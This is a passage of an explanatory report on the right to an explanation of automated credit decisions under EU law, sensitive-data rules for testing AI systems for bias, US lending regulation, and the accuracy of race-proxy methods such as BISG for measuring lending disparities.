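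In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK's first victory.

### When the right applies

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Under Article 15(1)(h), the company must also disclose that it makes such decisions, and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

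A credit agency could try to avoid both articles by saying that it only calculates a number and the phone operator decides. The operator could then say that it does not know how the agency calculated the number. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The Court had suspended CK's case for about a year to wait for that ruling, which did not settle how much a company must explain.

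### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful". The equivalent word in the Dutch version of the GDPR stresses usefulness, and the Romanian one relevance. The English and German words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The court held that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It also reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Lawyers had argued for years about whether this right existed, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble.

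The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if its method is complicated, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. So the agency need not send CK its algorithm, more because the algorithm alone would not help her than because it is secret. The data protection lawyer Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, reads the ruling as favouring access in principle without creating a general duty to disclose algorithms.

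The judges also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, under the hypothetical bank's linear formula, an applicant with an income of €30,000, two missed payments and four years in the job scored 0.46 and needed 0.50. The bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €40,000, missed only one payment or spent eight years in the job. Such a letter is easy to understand, but like other counterfactual explanations, it reveals part of the method and can help attackers who are looking for training records.

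Such a letter may be enough, but the judges said only that the Vienna court could find this kind of information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says only that it "could in particular be appropriate". A very short letter would probably not be enough. If the bank mentioned only the €40,000, the applicant would not learn that missed payments counted, and would have no reason to check whether both were real. Applicants can ask for a copy of their data under another part of Article 15, but a copy does not show which entries affected the decision.

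If the agency really had produced two contradictory results, CK was also entitled to an explanation of the difference between them.

CK did not clearly win the right to check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court had warned that access would be worthless if companies could give false information. The Court of Justice answered that the explanation must cover the method "actually applied", but it did not say that CK must receive enough material to test this herself, so it matters who else can check.

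### Who weighs the secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal such a secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed in each case.

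A company that believes an explanation would disclose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides, instead of the company, whether the person may see all, part or none of it. The authority or court should prefer a form of disclosure that protects the rights of others, but its decision should not leave the person with no information at all. Officials at data protection authorities have a legal duty of secrecy, so showing them a formula is less risky for the company than sending it to a customer.

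The same procedure covers the expert's list of other people's scores. The Vienna court had asked whether it could examine such data alone or whether CK should get the data in pseudonymised form, and it now has to decide that itself. A judge could, for instance, check whether people with data like CK's received similar scores, without CK learning anything about them.

This helps an applicant whose bank cites earlier borrowers' privacy as a reason to withhold information, because an authority can check that claim even though the applicant still cannot. The ruling gives little guidance on how to weigh the interests, so two authorities could easily reach different results on the same facts. The procedure also depends on the authority understanding what it receives. The Vienna court needed an expert for a credit score that seems to have rested on a few factors. With a neural network, an official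 would learn little from reading the weights and would have to run tests on the model. The procedure also starts only if the company admits that it is withholding something. If the company sends a vague letter and calls it complete, the customer has to complain first, as CK did.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 22 covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, or scores on which someone else relies heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and many systems for managing workers. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer must provide it. In a case like CK's, the deployer would be the phone operator,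 which may know very little about how the agency calculated the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

It is not entirely clear when people can start to use Article 86. The Act's original timetable set the date as 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, postponed the main rules for systems such as credit scoring to December 2027. Article 86 does not seem to be among the postponed articles, so the August date appears to stand. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, and a company could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until they take effect.

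### Drivers who asked together

The right of access belongs to individuals, but people can exercise it together. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and handled ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

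In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown that a human played a meaningful part in the decision. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the software's result. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee merely approve what the software decided.

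One driver's file shows only that driver's trips and pay. A union that collects hundreds of files can compare them to see, for example, whether drivers with similar hours and ratings earn different amounts. Many workers might find this useful. FES, a German political foundation, cites a 2024 survey in which 42.3% of workers in the EU said algorithmic management influenced their work.

### The proposal to limit access requests

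Companies can already refuse a request, or charge for it, if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to also let them refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal, part of a package of amendments to several digital laws called the Digital Omnibus, would also make it easier for a company to justify calling a request excessive.

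The proposal responds to a real problem. Some people file requests hoping the company will refuse, so that they can claim compensation, and others offer to withdraw a request for a payment. The Commission gives both as examples of abuse. Even an honest request can be a lot of work for a small firm, which may have to search years of emails and black out the names of everyone else in them. The Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that estimate covers the whole package, so it does not show how much abusive requests cost. A note in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the Commission maintains it does not intend to weaken protection.

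The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tried to do part of that work in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which Turki reported on in November 2026. They took four workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, that had ended in successful claims or action by regulators, and asked how each might have gone under the proposed rules.

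Their main objection is that an employer could reject a request because the worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. Workers would then have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information the employer already has. Uber made this argument in the Amsterdam district court in 2021, claiming that the drivers were abusing the right of access, and lost. The proposal would also narrow a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that a patient could have a free first copy of medical records, even though the patient wanted them for a claim against a dentist.

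The second objection concerns automated decisions. Workers can currently argue that automation was not necessary for their contract because a human could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough by itself, so Uber could more easily argue that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers.

Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec chose cases that had gone against the companies, so their study shows what workers might lose from the change, but not how common abuse is. Still, the first objection seems right. A rule against using requests to extract money would deal with the Commission's examples. A test of purpose goes much further, because a person who wants to contest a decision is usually also preparing for a dispute.

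The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. They too want to make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that the Council of the EU's press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026), does not specify how much easier. The proposed change to Article 22 has met more resistance. The member states' first compromise dropped it, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In June, MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a draft report in the European Parliament also largely kept the existing safeguards on automated decisions.

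None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The drivers' route remains open until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

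### What one explanation can show

A good explanation can expose a mistake, such as a missed payment by someone else with the same name, or show that a company used data it should not have. The expert in Vienna gave sex as an example of the data behind the score. If the agency had to tell CK that it would have rated a man with the same record as creditworthy, she would have strong evidence of discrimination in her own case.

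But even a complete and honest explanation can't reveal a group disparity. The bank's formula uses only income, missed payments and years in the job, so two applicants with the same three numbers get the same score and the same letter, whether they belong to group A or group B. If members of group B earn €10,000 less on average and are otherwise similar, their average score is 0.04 lower, and the bank will probably refuse more of them. None of their letters would show this, because each letter compares one applicant with the threshold.

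Refused applicants could pool their letters, as the drivers could pool their files, but they would find it harder to detect discrimination. If all 440 shared their letters and stated their group, 120 of the letters, or 27%, would come from group B. That share looks suspicious only to someone who knows that group B made up 20% of all applicants. The refused applicants couldn't easily learn this, because the 560 people who got loans have little reason to write to the bank. The letters also don't show who would have repaid. Only some refused applicants would take part, and those who suspect discrimination might be more willing than others, which would distort the count. A drivers' union could make a better comparison, because drivers whom the software favours also have files and may be willing to share them.

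An authority or court can see more than any applicant. The expert's list would have given the Vienna court a year of other people's scores. But to compare scores across ethnic groups, the court would also need to know each person's ethnicity. Credit agencies normally do not record it, and Article 4a of the AI Act allows companies to process it for bias testing only under strict conditions.

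## Why does testing for discrimination need the data that privacy law restricts?

A lender that records nobody's ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups differently, and it will have great difficulty finding out.

### What the overall figures hide

The hypothetical bank approved 560 of its 1,000 applicants (56%) and 525 of the 700 who would have repaid (75%). Group A counts four times as much as group B in both figures because it has four times as many people. The bank could have reached 75% by approving three quarters of the repayers in each group, or by approving 525 of group A's 560 repayers and none of group B's 140. It actually approved 80% of the repayers in group A and 55% in group B, but an auditor who sees only the overall figure can't tell which of the three happened.

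Leaving ethnicity out of the model doesn't close the gap. Suppose the model approves 70% of applicants from the north of the city and 20% from the south, regardless of group. In group A, 640 applicants live in the north and 160 in the south, so the bank approves 448 + 32 = 480 of them, or 60%. In group B, 80 live in the north and 120 in the south, so it approves 56 + 24 = 80, or 40%, which leaves the same 20-point gap as before.

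The district here is a proxy, an input that carries information about the missing attribute. It is a poor proxy because only 43% of southern applicants belong to group B, so anyone who assumed that a southern applicant did would be wrong 57% of the time.

The bank could drop the district too, but income or job history may carry some of the same information, and the model gets worse at predicting repayment with each useful input it loses. The bank needs the data it left out to find the proxies. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives the example of an agency that looks for fraud among students who claim a higher grant for living away from their parents. It selects students by type of education, age and distance from the parental home. To learn whether these three facts are proxies for ethnicity, the agency has to try to predict students' ethnicity from them,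 alone and together, because inputs that reveal nothing about ethnicity separately may reveal it in combination.

Van Bekkum based this invented example on a real audit of the Dutch student finance agency. The auditors had no ethnicity data, so they tested for bias against groups that the law does not protect. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably have misled them, because those statistics describe all residents, not just students with grants.

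### The ban in Article 9 and its exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing special category data unless an exception applies. EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds: age, disability, sex, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. All of these except age and sex are special category data. To process data on age or sex, an organisation needs only an ordinary legal ground, such as a legitimate interest, which De Luca and Federico (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR*, describe as easier to establish.

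Lawyers disagreed about whether the exceptions already allowed organisations to test for bias on the other four grounds. Some discrimination law specialists thought data protection was no real obstacle, and one wanted to "myth bust" the idea that it was. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) checked the exceptions one by one in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* and reached the opposite conclusion.

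The most obvious exception is explicit consent, but people must give it freely. Job and loan applicants may fear rejection if they refuse to state their ethnicity. An employer could wait until it has filled the post and then ask the people it rejected, but if too many refuse, the answers no longer represent the whole group.

Another exception covers legal claims, but only those that someone has brought or is about to bring, so it does not help a bank that wants to prevent claims. The exceptions for employment law, substantial public interest, and research and statistics depend on a specific EU or national law. In 2023 van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no such law for testing AI systems in any member state, although a Finnish duty to assess equality might have come close. The United Kingdom had adopted such a law while it was still a member.

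Their reading is more convincing. They found no detailed argument for the other view, and while the GDPR was still a draft, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that it should explicitly allow collecting data to fight discrimination, but the legislators did not take this up. Guessing people's ethnicity from their surnames does not avoid the ban either, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can also be special category data.

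### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 supplied the missing law by allowing providers of high-risk AI systems to process special category data, under six conditions, to detect and correct bias. De Luca and Federico reported uncertainty about whether this provision lifted the GDPR's ban by itself or whether providers still needed something else, such as explicit consent. Van Bekkum argued that the provision was the kind of law that the GDPR's public-interest exception requires, and the EU's data protection authorities have since taken the same view.

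Article 10(5) did not cover deployers, so a bank that bought its scoring model could not rely on it to test the model on its own applicants. By van Bekkum's reading, it also covered only bias in the data used to develop a system, not bias that arises when a customer uses the system in a different setting. It did not apply to systems outside the high-risk list, such as dating apps. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the dating app Breeze was allowed and obliged to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but the AI Act would not have let Breeze collect the data it needed to do so.

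Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 deleted paragraph 5 and put a new Article 4a in its place. The first paragraph of Article 4a repeats the permission for providers of high-risk systems. The second extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, so it covers both Breeze and a bank that buys its model. The same six conditions apply to everyone:

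| Condition | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The bank first considers whether it can test without real ethnicity records |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Codes replace names, and the marketing software cannot read the file |
| Strict, documented access and duties of confidentiality | A few named testers can open the file, but loan officers cannot |
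| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | The file stays inside the bank, which is awkward for outside auditors |
| Deletion once the bank has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The bank cannot keep the file indefinitely in case it becomes useful |
| A written record of why the data were strictly necessary | The bank explains why other data would not have worked |

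The first condition is hard to apply. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, and to make them realistic the bank needs a sample of real people whose ethnicity it knows. It may therefore have to rely on Article 4a even to create this alternative. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* describes other methods as understudied, so a bank may struggle to prove that none of them would have been good enough.

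If the bank retrains its model every year, the gap can come back. If the bank has deleted the data, it may then have to ask a new set of applicants for the same information, and an applicant who sues two years later may find that the evidence is gone.

### How strict is "strictly necessary"?

Before turning to the six conditions, the bank has to show that it strictly needs the data to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum interprets this requirement using two older judgments of the Court of Justice. In *Schecke*, the Court rejected a measure because a less intrusive one could have achieved its aim. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it faulted a law on storing communications data for lacking precise limits.

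A bank that follows these judgments would write down which bias it is looking for and how it will measure it before asking anyone about their ethnicity. It would also ask as few people as possible. By a standard statistical calculation, a random sample of about 300 applicants would have roughly an 80% chance of revealing a gap of 20 percentage points. The other 700 would not have to disclose their ethnicity. But detecting a gap of five points would require a sample about 16 times as large, so even the smallest adequate sample can include many people.

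According to Van Bekkum, it is also hard to show that data are strictly necessary for an aim that nobody has defined precisely. The AI Act does not define bias, and while measuring a gap is fairly exact, deciding whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination is not.

### Permission without a duty

Article 4a's second paragraph states that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. Article 10(2) does require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but for systems such as credit scoring this duty applies only from 2 December 2027. If the bank builds its own model, it will have to look for bias from that date. If it buys the model, the vendor has that duty and the bank may choose whether to test.

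Banks have some reason not to test for discrimination, because a test that finds a gap between groups produces evidence that refused applicants could use against the bank. Discrimination is illegal whether or not the bank tests, but it is much harder to prove without a test.

The lack of a duty to test also makes it harder for a bank to test voluntarily. Article 4a can lift the ban in Article 9, but the bank still needs an ordinary legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. Van Bekkum considered the legal duty to look for bias the most plausible ground, but a bank that buys its model has no such duty under the AI Act. Such a bank would probably have to rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding discrimination, which means telling applicants and letting them object. If many object, the sample may no longer be representative.

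### Is the wider rule a good idea?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lowering the standard through Article 4a. The draft required the processing to be only "necessary" for high-risk systems, and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) presented the change as a way of "facilitating compliance with the data protection laws", and treated the whole package as too technical to need an impact assessment.

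The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), which supported the wider rule in principle. They reasoned that collecting sensitive data puts the people in the test at risk, but that undetected bias may harm everyone the system later assesses. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete.

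But the two authorities asked for several changes and got most of them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the Council and Parliament restored the standard of strict necessity. The final text limits the second paragraph to bias that is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The authorities had wanted an example of a system outside the high-risk list that would justify using such data, and the preamble now gives tools that score applications for public permits or licences. They had also complained that the draft left it unclear whether the second paragraph created a duty, so the final text says that it does not. They did not get a separate requirement that the risk from the bias be serious enough to justify using the data.

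EDRi remained opposed. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint paper with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, argues that the rule could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also argues that pseudonymisation may not offer enough protection, because AI tools have become good at identifying the people behind the codes. And most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to systems outside the high-risk list, so regulators may struggle to notice when a company misuses the data.

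The last objection is the strongest. The developer of a minor app can decide for itself that it strictly needs its customers' ethnicity, write down the reasons and start collecting. Data protection authorities can check those reasons, but only if they learn about the collection. Requiring developers to notify them would have been a simple remedy.

Even so, extending the permission to deployers seems right. A vendor that sells one model to 50 banks does not know who applies to each of them. Only the bank can see how the model treats its own applicants, and the old rule did not allow it to look for a gap in that treatment.

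### Lending in the United States

In the United States, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and to report the answers. Applicants can decline, but if they apply in person, the lender must then record this information based on their appearance and surname. But for most other loans, such as car loans and credit cards, Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about race, with a narrow exception for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in lending.

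The EU restricts data on traits such as race mainly to protect privacy, while Regulation B in the US does so to stop lenders from discriminating. Either way, auditors may lack the data they need to test for discrimination. To test car lenders, American regulators have had to estimate borrowers' race from names and addresses.

Section 1071 of a 2010 law will require a third group, lenders to small businesses, to collect data on those loans, including the race and sex of the business owners. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* gives 1 January 2028 as the new compliance date.

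The US government was removing one of the main reasons to test for unequal effects while the EU was making such tests easier. Disparate impact is the American term for a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, like the bank's preference for the north of the city. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on this concept as far as the law allows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from the regulation and adopted the proposal almost unchanged in April 2026.

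Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency responsible for ECOA has read it as excluding disparate impact. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the rule. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the opponents included state attorneys general and members of Congress. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, less than a week before Article 4a did.

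Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, and looked instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Under this approach, the 20-point gap would not by itself violate federal credit law. Someone would have to show that the bank intended to discriminate, for instance that it chose the district as a stand-in for race.

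Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns lenders not to stop testing for unequal effects, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may also disagree with the CFPB's reading of ECOA. For now, mortgage lenders have both the data and a legal reason to examine them, while a credit card company in a state without its own rule generally has neither.

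### Objections to collecting the data

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus et al., 2021) draws on interviews with 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Many could not get the demographic data they felt they needed. But before collection became easier, the researchers wanted answers about who defines the groups, whether consent means anything, and whether private companies should be inferring people's ethnicity at all.

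Defining the groups is difficult. The Court of Justice has held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin. An organisation can let people describe themselves or apply fixed criteria, such as a parent's country of birth, but the two methods will sometimes put the same person in different groups. Van Bekkum finds no established best practice.

Errors of this kind tend to hide discrimination. Suppose the bank records 10% of each group as members of the other, regardless of whether it approved them. Its records would then show 740 people in group A, with 440 approvals (59%), and 260 in group B, with 120 approvals (46%). The measured gap would shrink from 20 points to about 13, although the bank's decisions are the same. Small measured gaps therefore need careful interpretation, but measuring is still useful because the bank would notice that something was wrong.

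Distrust can distort the results more. Suppose everybody states their ethnicity except half of the 120 people in group B whom the bank refused. The bank would count 80 approvals among 140 members of group B, or 57%, against 60% in group A. The gap would almost disappear because the people with the most reason to distrust the bank did not answer. It might help to ask only after the decision, or to have someone other than the bank ask, but changing the questionnaire would not repair the bank's reputation.

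People who refuse to answer may be right to worry. The Dutch tax authority kept records of childcare benefit applicants' second nationality for years after it should have deleted them, and used nationality to help select applications for fraud checks. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million. Nationality is not special category data, but the case shows that sensitive data can be kept too long and misused once it has been collected. Article 4a is usually cited in reply because it requires strict access control and limits re-use, but the tax authority was breaking rules that already existed, so deletion is probably the more valuable safeguard.

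Sensitive data collected with good intentions can later be used for persecution. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers used those registers to find Jews, and about three quarters of the country's Jewish population were killed. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied figures on where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army round them up. The people who answered the questions could not have known who would later use their answers, and a new government can repeal any safeguard the law provides today.

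Supporters of collection can answer that leaving ethnicity out of the records doesn't hide it very well, because anyone with a list of surnames and addresses can make a fair guess. Meanwhile, nobody measures the discrimination that group B faces now. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius regard the ability to test as a rather strong argument for an exception. But the supporters' answer is only partly convincing, because a guess is less dangerous than a list in which people have stated their own ethnicity.

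The risk depends largely on how many such lists exist and how long they are kept. A sample of 300 people that the bank deletes after the test would be of little use to a future persecutor. Permanent files at thousands of companies would be much more useful, which is why EDRi's worry about sensitive data becoming normal deserves attention. Van Bekkum suggests that a trusted third party that already holds the data, such as a national statistics office, could in some cases supply them in anonymised form. The bank would then not have to ask applicants about their ethnicity. In countries where the statistics office does not record ethnicity, someone would still have to ask people about it or guess it.

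## Can fairness be measured by guessing who belongs to which group?

An auditor who compares approval rates between groups doesn't need to know for certain which group each applicant belongs to. Good estimates could be enough if their errors cancel out over many applicants. American regulators and lenders have relied on this idea for years because most lenders there aren't allowed to ask about race. The method sometimes works very well, but it can also make a large gap in approval rates almost disappear.

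### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers led by Marc Elliott proposed in its current form in 2009. For each person, it estimates the probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic categories. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the agency applied it to car loans and other credit:

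1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the racial and ethnic make-up of the people who have each name.
2. Find the small census area that contains the applicant's address.
3. Calculate what share of each category's national population lives in that area.
4. Combine the two sources with Bayes' theorem.

For a category $r$, a surname $s$ and an area $g$, the last step is

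$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}.$$

The CFPB gives the example of a person named Smith in California, using the whole state in place of the small area. About 22.2% of Smiths are Black, and 6.0% of Black adults in the US live in California. Multiplying these gives 1.34%. The same products for all six categories add up to 8.06%, so the probability that this Smith is Black is 1.34 / 8.06, or about 16.6%. This is lower than 22.2% because California has 12% of all US adults but only 6% of Black adults.

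The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. If Black people called Jones are more likely than other Black people to live in a certain neighbourhood, the estimates for that neighbourhood will be inaccurate. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, tested the method on Florida voters and found that it was consistently poor at estimating the size of small groups. Within a group, the errors tended to go in the same direction, so they did not cancel out. The census data add further errors because, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out, the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

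The CFPB checked BISG against 190,435 mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race, after dropping 12% of the original sample, nearly all because the surname was not on the list. Given a random Black applicant and a random applicant who was not Black, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. It was much worse at recognising Native American and multiracial applicants.

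A method can rank people well by their probability of belonging to a group and still label them wrongly. Only 39% of the Black applicants had an estimated probability of at least 80% of being Black, and 12% had one below 10%. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* notes that BISG was never designed to label individual records. It is safer to add up the probabilities, so that two people who each have a 50% chance of belonging to a group together count as one member. Researchers do not always do this. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* used BISG results that a credit bureau had produced from its files, and assigned each borrower the single most likely race.

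Patterns in labelling errors can also distort measured lending gaps. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, report that BISG labelled 28.0% of non-white voters in three southern states as white. They work for a company that has developed a rival method, but earlier studies they review found similar errors, and one found this mistake especially common in wealthy neighbourhoods. That should exaggerate a lending gap, because it removes the most likely borrowers from the minority group. However, a different study in their review found that BISG's errors understated gaps in small-business lending by as much as 43%.

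### Why the same method can shrink a gap or inflate it

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain how both can happen. Let $Y$ be 1 if the bank approves an applicant and 0 if not, let $A$ be the applicant's group, and let $Z$ be the proxy, such as a district or a surname. The probability-weighted estimate of group $u$'s approval rate counts each applicant as a fraction of a member:

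$$\hat{\mu}(u) = \frac{\sum_i P(A=u \mid Z_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i P(A=u \mid Z_i)}.$$

Write $1_u$ for a number that is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. With many applicants, the estimate approaches the first expression below, while the true rate is the second:

$$\frac{E\big[E(1_u \mid Z)\,E(Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{E\big[E(1_u Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)}.$$

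The estimate multiplies two averages within each district, and the true rate averages the product. The difference between an average product and a product of averages is the covariance, so the error is

$$\hat{\mu}(u) - \mu(u) = -\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(1_u, Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)}.$$

Suppose the hypothetical bank's 1,000 applicants live in two districts, 500 in each. Group B makes up 10% of the first district and 30% of the second. In both districts, the bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

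| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 270 of 450 approved | 20 of 50 approved | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Second district | 210 of 350 approved | 60 of 150 approved | 270 of 500 (54%) |

The auditor can see only the last column and the make-up of each district. The weighted estimate for group A is (0.9 × 290 + 0.7 × 270) / 800, or 56.25%. For group B it is (0.1 × 290 + 0.3 × 270) / 200, or 55%. The auditor therefore estimates a gap of 1.25 percentage points, when the true gap is 20.

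The error formula gives the same result. The covariance between belonging to group B and getting a loan is −0.018 in the first district and −0.042 in the second, which averages to −0.03. Dividing by group B's share of 0.2 and reversing the sign gives an error of 15 percentage points, so the true rate of 40% is estimated as 55%. For group A, the average covariance is +0.03 and the share is 0.8, so the true rate of 60% is estimated as 56.25%.

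The method errs by assigning every group in a district the same approval rate. For members of group B in the first district, it uses the district's overall rate of 58%, although the bank approved only 40% of them. Adding more applicants would not help, because the data would still not show which group's members got the loans within each district.

The method is exactly right when neighbours from different groups are approved at the same rate. If the bank approved 70% of applicants from the north of the city and 20% from the south, regardless of group, the weighted estimates would be 60% and 40%, matching the groups' true approval rates. Probability weighting can therefore detect discrimination that works through where people live, but it barely detects discrimination by a loan officer who treats neighbours from different groups differently.

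Surnames help the auditor distinguish between applicants who live in the same area. Suppose they let the auditor sort the bank's applicants into one set of 800 people, of whom 5% belong to group B, and another of 200, of whom 80% do. If the bank still approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B in both sets, the estimated gap rises to 11.25 points, a little more than half the true gap of 20. This proxy's correlation with actual membership is 0.75, which is comparable to the 0.70 for Black applicants and 0.81 for Hispanic applicants that BISG reached in the CFPB's test.

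Giving each person a definite label causes a different error. Most people in both of the bank's districts belong to group A, so an auditor who labelled everyone by their most likely group would find no members of group B. Where groups live further apart, labelling can exaggerate the gap in approval rates. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from the advantaged group and 30 from the other, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the other, but an auditor using the labels would calculate 100% and 0%.

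Both errors appear in real data. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included the applicants' race, and tried to estimate the gaps in approval rates from location alone. The public file contains no surnames, so this was not a full test of BISG. Labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them, because most people lived in places where lenders approved white applicants more often than their neighbours. The results with labels also depended heavily on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning one. When the auditor had to be 90% sure, 63% of applicants got no label.

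The CFPB used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013. Critics objected that the method exaggerates discrimination, and there is evidence that it does when analysts use it to assign each person to a single group. But the CFPB reported in 2014 that it used the probabilities themselves. In the mortgage data, using the probabilities understated discrimination.

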